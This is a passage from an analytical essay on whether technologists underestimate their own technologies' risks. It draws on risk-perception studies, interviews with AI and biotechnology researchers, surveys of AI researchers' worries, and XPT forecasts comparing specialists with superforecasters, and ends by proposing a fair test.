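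Sjöberg used this result to question whether expertise reassures experts. People might instead form an attitude to a technology first and then decide to study it partly because of that attitude. His surveys of the general population support this doubt. People who knew more about a risk tended to rate it lower, but the correlation was only about 0.2, so knowledge accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in ratings. When people rated their own knowledge, the correlation disappeared.

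*Radiation risk perception* (2014) compared 332 Belgian experts who were regularly exposed to radiation with 1,020 members of the public. The experts rated nuclear waste and an accident at a nuclear installation as less risky than the public did, but medical X-rays and natural radiation as more risky. If familiarity simply made radiation seem harmless, the experts should have rated all four lower.

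Two explanations fit the Belgian pattern. The experts may have based their ratings on dose, since most people get far more radiation from natural sources and medical scans than from nuclear power. But people who work at nuclear installations also have a professional interest in the reputation of reactors and waste stores, and none in that of natural radiation. If hospital radiologists, by comparison, rated X-rays low and nuclear waste high, professional interest would be the better explanation.

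### When a lower rating is a mistake

A gap between technologists' and the public's estimates of a risk does not show whether technologists underestimate it. Suppose technologists put the chance of a disaster at 2% and the public puts it at 10%. If the true chance is 1%, both groups overestimate it, though technologists are closer. If it is 5%, technologists underestimate it and the public overestimates it. If it is 20%, both groups underestimate it.

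Technologists and the public may be judging different things. Sjöberg asked 157 people to rate 43 risks and compared the average ratings. The perceived size of a risk followed the probability of a bad outcome almost exactly (a correlation of 0.97). Demand for action on a risk followed the severity of the outcome (0.81) and had little connection with the perceived size of the risk (0.17). An engineer who calls the risk from a waste store "small" and a neighbour who wants it closed could therefore agree about both the probability of a leak and the damage it would do.

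Experts are sometimes more worried than the public. Sjöberg notes that they often warn about smoking, alcohol and radon in homes while the public pays little attention. He distinguishes "protectors", who tend to warn about dangers, from "promoters", who worry about the economic cost of reducing them too drastically. His example of a promoter is a lecturer who complained about money spent on "phantom risks". He also quotes an earthquake specialist with the opposite complaint, that public support for safety measures fades within a year or so of each disaster.

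Professional interest could explain why some experts give low estimates of risk and others give high ones. Fear of reactors threatens a nuclear engineer's work, but fear of earthquakes brings money to seismology. The high estimates in the Lugar Survey came from specialists in preventing attacks, whose interests were closer to the seismologist's. If income shapes estimates, only people who profit from the technology itself should give low ones, while people whose work is to guard against it should give high ones.

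Biologists appear to have overestimated the danger of recombinant DNA, a technology they built themselves, at least so far. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, scientists agreed to limit their own research on the technique, which combines genetic material from different organisms, but it has turned out to be quite safe. One biologist believes that his colleagues drew too broad a lesson from this and concluded "that there was nothing to worry about" in their field.

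### Interviews with AI and biotechnology researchers

That biologist was one of 15 researchers and technologists whom Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*. About half worked on AI and half on biotechnology, and more than a third were at the top of their field. Most worked in the United States. The interviews covered attitudes to catastrophic risk and its governance, so they can show how such researchers think about danger but not whether their probability estimates are too low.

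Nathan and Hyams were struck by what they call the "engineering mindset", a curiosity about how things work that can leave little room for questions of policy. One senior AI researcher said he would rather not think about policy, because he found it "boring and distressing". A computer scientist said that developers of general AI know someone will have to create institutions to control it, but think of this as "somebody else's job". These remarks fit the narrow training mechanism, except that the researchers knew the social questions existed and preferred to work on something else.

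Several interviewees said that technical work attracts the strongest problem-solvers because it pays best. One described people with technical skills and an interest in policy leaving Washington for better-paid research in California. But incentives can also favour caution. A company that sold the DNA for a lethal virus could be ruined if a customer released it, and many suppliers belong to a voluntary consortium that covers around 80% of orders. One scientist who helped set it up had to overcome opposition from people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility for selling smallpox to someone who released it.

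The people who described their colleagues as indifferent often had detailed views on governance themselves, especially for fields close to their own. A researcher who had watched rules develop for DNA synthesis was "amazed" to find none for the design of new proteins. Nathan and Hyams suggest that scientists may care about these questions more than they admit to one another, or that the interviews may have attracted the minority who care. Either way, Nathan and Hyams worry that the people best placed to change a technology early on are often not the ones thinking about its dangers.

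The dispute over "gain of function" research comes closest to directly testing builders' judgment of a catastrophic risk against outsiders'. In 2011, scientists altered the H5N1 influenza virus so it could spread between ferrets, to learn how dangerous viruses might spread between people. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape from a laboratory. The scientists who ran the experiments replied that the critics exaggerated this risk and ignored improvements in biosecurity. No pandemic has since settled which side judged the probability correctly.

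### What AI researchers worry about

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and found, contrary to their expectations, that researchers and the public assessed and prioritised the risks of AI in similar ways. The two groups differed more about the benefits. The similarity is some evidence against the idea that building AI blinds people to its dangers, but the figures for the public came from earlier surveys, so differences in wording or timing could have hidden some disagreement.

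The survey also asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, gives the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Of 3,718 people, 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 9.9% other misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk.

The 3.4% figure leaves out some closely related worries. Another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, 2.0% advanced AI and 1.0% human disempowerment. Adding these to existential risk gives 10.4%, almost the same as malicious use. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because one answer could fall under several topics. (The percentages for all topics add up to about 137%.)

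A person's main worry is also weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction but is certain to spread misinformation could reasonably name misinformation as their main worry. The results are therefore compatible with the median of at least 5% in the AI Impacts survey. The 3.4% figure also doesn't show that researchers underestimate the risk of extinction, since the public might name it just as rarely.

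The answers are more useful for testing the mechanisms. Narrow training should make researchers overlook what attackers do with AI, but malicious use was the most common worry. Karanam adds that few people described a specific use, attacker or consequence, so many may recognise the danger without having thought it through. The share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry, although the income mechanism predicts a lower share in industry. But so few people in either group named it that the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

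Other surveys do find AI experts less worried than the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which US voters considered large-scale risks to society more likely and more severe than AI experts did. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 Americans and 1,000 published AI researchers, in which the researchers were much more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on medicine, the economy and education. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 59% of the public and 46% of AI researchers agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it.

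LEAP found a gap in the other direction. Its median expert gave a 62% chance of a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050, compared with 35% for the median member of the public. Both the panels and the questions differ. LEAP asked for the probability of a defined event, whereas people who give an optimistic answer about medicine or the economy are weighing benefits against harms. A researcher who expects large benefits may sound relaxed about AI and still give a serious accident a high probability.

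How people judge AI's risks may depend less on their knowledge of AI than on their knowledge of its dangers. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) cites research in which people who knew more about AI tended to "underestimate" its risks, although that term assumes the true size of the risks is known. In Field's survey, by contrast, the researchers least familiar with AI safety were the least worried. A person can be very good at building AI systems while knowing little about research on how they might fail.

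### Specialists and outsiders in the XPT

In the XPT, specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions about several dangers, which allows a comparison that separate surveys do not. The table combines AI results summarised by Hadshar, biological results reported by Williams and nuclear results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. It gives median forecasts for 2100, and the last column shows the specialists' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

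| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists in that danger | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dead) | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Engineered pathogen catastrophe | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 |
| Natural pathogen catastrophe | 0.85% | 1% | 0.85 |
| Extinction from any pathogen | 1.01% | 0.012% | 84 |

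In six of the seven rows, specialists gave the higher forecast. The exception concerns natural disease, which nobody builds.

In the tournament's forecasts for nuclear weapons, the 13 nuclear specialists and the 45 experts from other fields both gave a median of 8% for a catastrophe, and 15 people who study existential risk in general gave 7.24%. The experts from other fields put the chance of extinction at 0.19%, the nuclear specialists at about three times that, and the existential risk researchers at 0.7%.

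Forecasts of a smaller nuclear disaster fit the argument better. The specialists gave a 4.5% chance that a single use of a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, while experts from other fields gave 6% and existential risk researchers gave 9%. Only four specialists answered, so one different forecast could have changed the result.

College graduates surveyed alongside the tournament gave median forecasts for nuclear risk by 2100 of 10% for catastrophe and 2% for extinction. The specialists' forecasts were lower than these but higher than the superforecasters'. The public's figures are weak evidence of the true risk, because extinction estimates from the same population were far lower when people answered in "1 in X" odds.

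The XPT's specialists mostly study dangers rather than build technology, so none of this directly tests the argument about builders. Peter McCluskey wrote, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that the organisers had apparently chosen experts for respectable publications related to catastrophic risks. Of the 14 biological specialists who started the tournament, Williams counts six in health security but only one in synthetic biology and one in bioengineering. Eight of the 14 were graduate students. Their forecasts therefore can't be taken as the view of people who make pathogens or gene-editing tools.

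### How worry selects risk specialists

People who study a danger usually chose to do so, and worry is an obvious reason. The Forecasting Research Institute told a commenter on Williams's report that its biological specialists were probably more concerned about catastrophic risk than people at an ordinary health security conference would be. A contributor to the online discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* wrote that people already worried about AI are more likely to answer voluntary surveys about it. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of experts dropped out of the XPT, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in such questions.

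Selection can create a large gap between builders and risk specialists even if no one's job changes their mind. Take 1,000 computer science graduates, of whom 200 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and 800 put it at 1%. Suppose they choose careers like this:

| Estimate at graduation | Build AI | Study AI safety | Do something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 1% | 640 | 8 | 152 |
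| Average estimate | 3.6% | 17.8% | 5.0% |

The average for all 1,000 graduates is 4.8%. The builders' average is somewhat lower, and the safety researchers' is far higher, at five times the builders'. The medians, which most surveys report, are further apart, at 1% for builders and 20% for safety researchers. In this example, a government that considered the graduates as a whole the best guide should raise the builders' average by about a third and cut the safety researchers' by almost three quarters.

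Selection distorts the smaller group more because a few dozen worried people can dominate it, while their absence has little effect on a group of hundreds of unworried builders. The safety researchers may still be right. If the people who first noticed good evidence of danger went into safety research, their higher estimates would reflect that evidence, and lowering them would be a mistake. The numbers in the example are invented, and no survey has followed real graduates into their careers in this way.

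Published AI researchers' median risk estimate is well above that of the XPT's superforecasters and well below that of the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026, although the three groups judged somewhat different outcomes. The researchers underestimate the risk if the safety leaders are closest to the truth, and overestimate it if the superforecasters are. Many published researchers do not help build the most capable systems, so their answers may differ from those of staff at the leading companies.

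### What a fair test would need

A fair test would recruit AI developers based on the work they do and ask them the same questions it asks risk specialists, scientists from other fields and general forecasters. Everyone would use the same threshold of harm, deadline and answer format. Answers would have to be anonymous so that employees could give figures their employers might dislike and academics could answer without fear of looking strange.

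Each group would also have to judge the others' fields, because otherwise general optimism could look like a blind spot about its own field. In these two invented cases, AI engineers and biologists each estimate the chance of a catastrophe from AI and from biotechnology.

| | Case 1: AI | Case 1: biotechnology | Case 2: AI | Case 2: biotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI engineers | 1% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
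| Biologists | 4% | 0.5% | 4% | 2% |

In both cases, the engineers rate AI at a quarter of the biologists' figure. In the first, the biologists also rate biotechnology at a quarter of the engineers' figure, so each group sees less danger in its own field. In the second, the engineers are four times as optimistic about everything. One number can separate the cases:

Own-field ratio = √[(engineers on AI ÷ biologists on AI) × (biologists on biotechnology ÷ engineers on biotechnology)]

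The ratio is 0.25 in the first case and 1 in the second. A value below 1 means that people rate the risks of their own field lower than outsiders do, after adjusting for general optimism. Nathan and Hyams's interviewees tended to see problems in neighbouring fields, which gives some reason to expect a value below 1.

Even a low ratio could mean that insiders' estimates are more accurate. To find out, researchers would need many questions about actual harms that can be answered within a few years, such as losses from AI-enabled fraud or the number of serious laboratory accidents. Suppose builders give each of ten independent events a 10% chance, and two happen. If their forecasts were exactly right, at least two events would still happen 26% of the time, so this result would be weak evidence of underestimation. If 20 out of 100 such events happened, the chance of a result at least that high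 under accurate forecasts would be about 0.2%, and underestimation would be the likely explanation.

Separating the mechanisms would take longer. Researchers could ask students for their estimates before they specialise, as in the Swedish study, and ask the same people again after five and ten years of work. A gap present at the start would suggest selection, while one that grew with experience would suggest familiarity, income or real knowledge. Scored forecasts could help distinguish knowledge from the other two.

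Such a test would be most reliable for harms that happen fairly often. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, short-run accuracy had no clear link with long-run forecasts, so technologists who judged the risks of fraud and accidents well could still overestimate or underestimate the risk of extinction.
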